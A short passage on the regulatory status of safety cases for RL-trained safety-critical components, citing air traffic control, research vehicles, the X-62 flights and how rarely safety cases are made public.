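No authority has publicly accepted a safety case for a safety-critical component trained by RL. According to the air traffic control example, the United Kingdom has no established route for approving such a component and no precedent for a trial in live traffic. The model car and delivery vehicle cases were research exercises, and neither team submitted its case to a regulator. The US Air Force let RL agents fly the X-62, but those flights relied on separate safety trips and a pilot who could take over.

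An authority may have accepted such a case without publishing it. Sivakumar notes that complete safety cases are seldom public, partly because they can reveal a design to competitors or attackers. An RL component could also be part of a larger product whose safety case hardly mentions how the component was trained. Because manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, NHTSA may never see the safety case for a driving policy.
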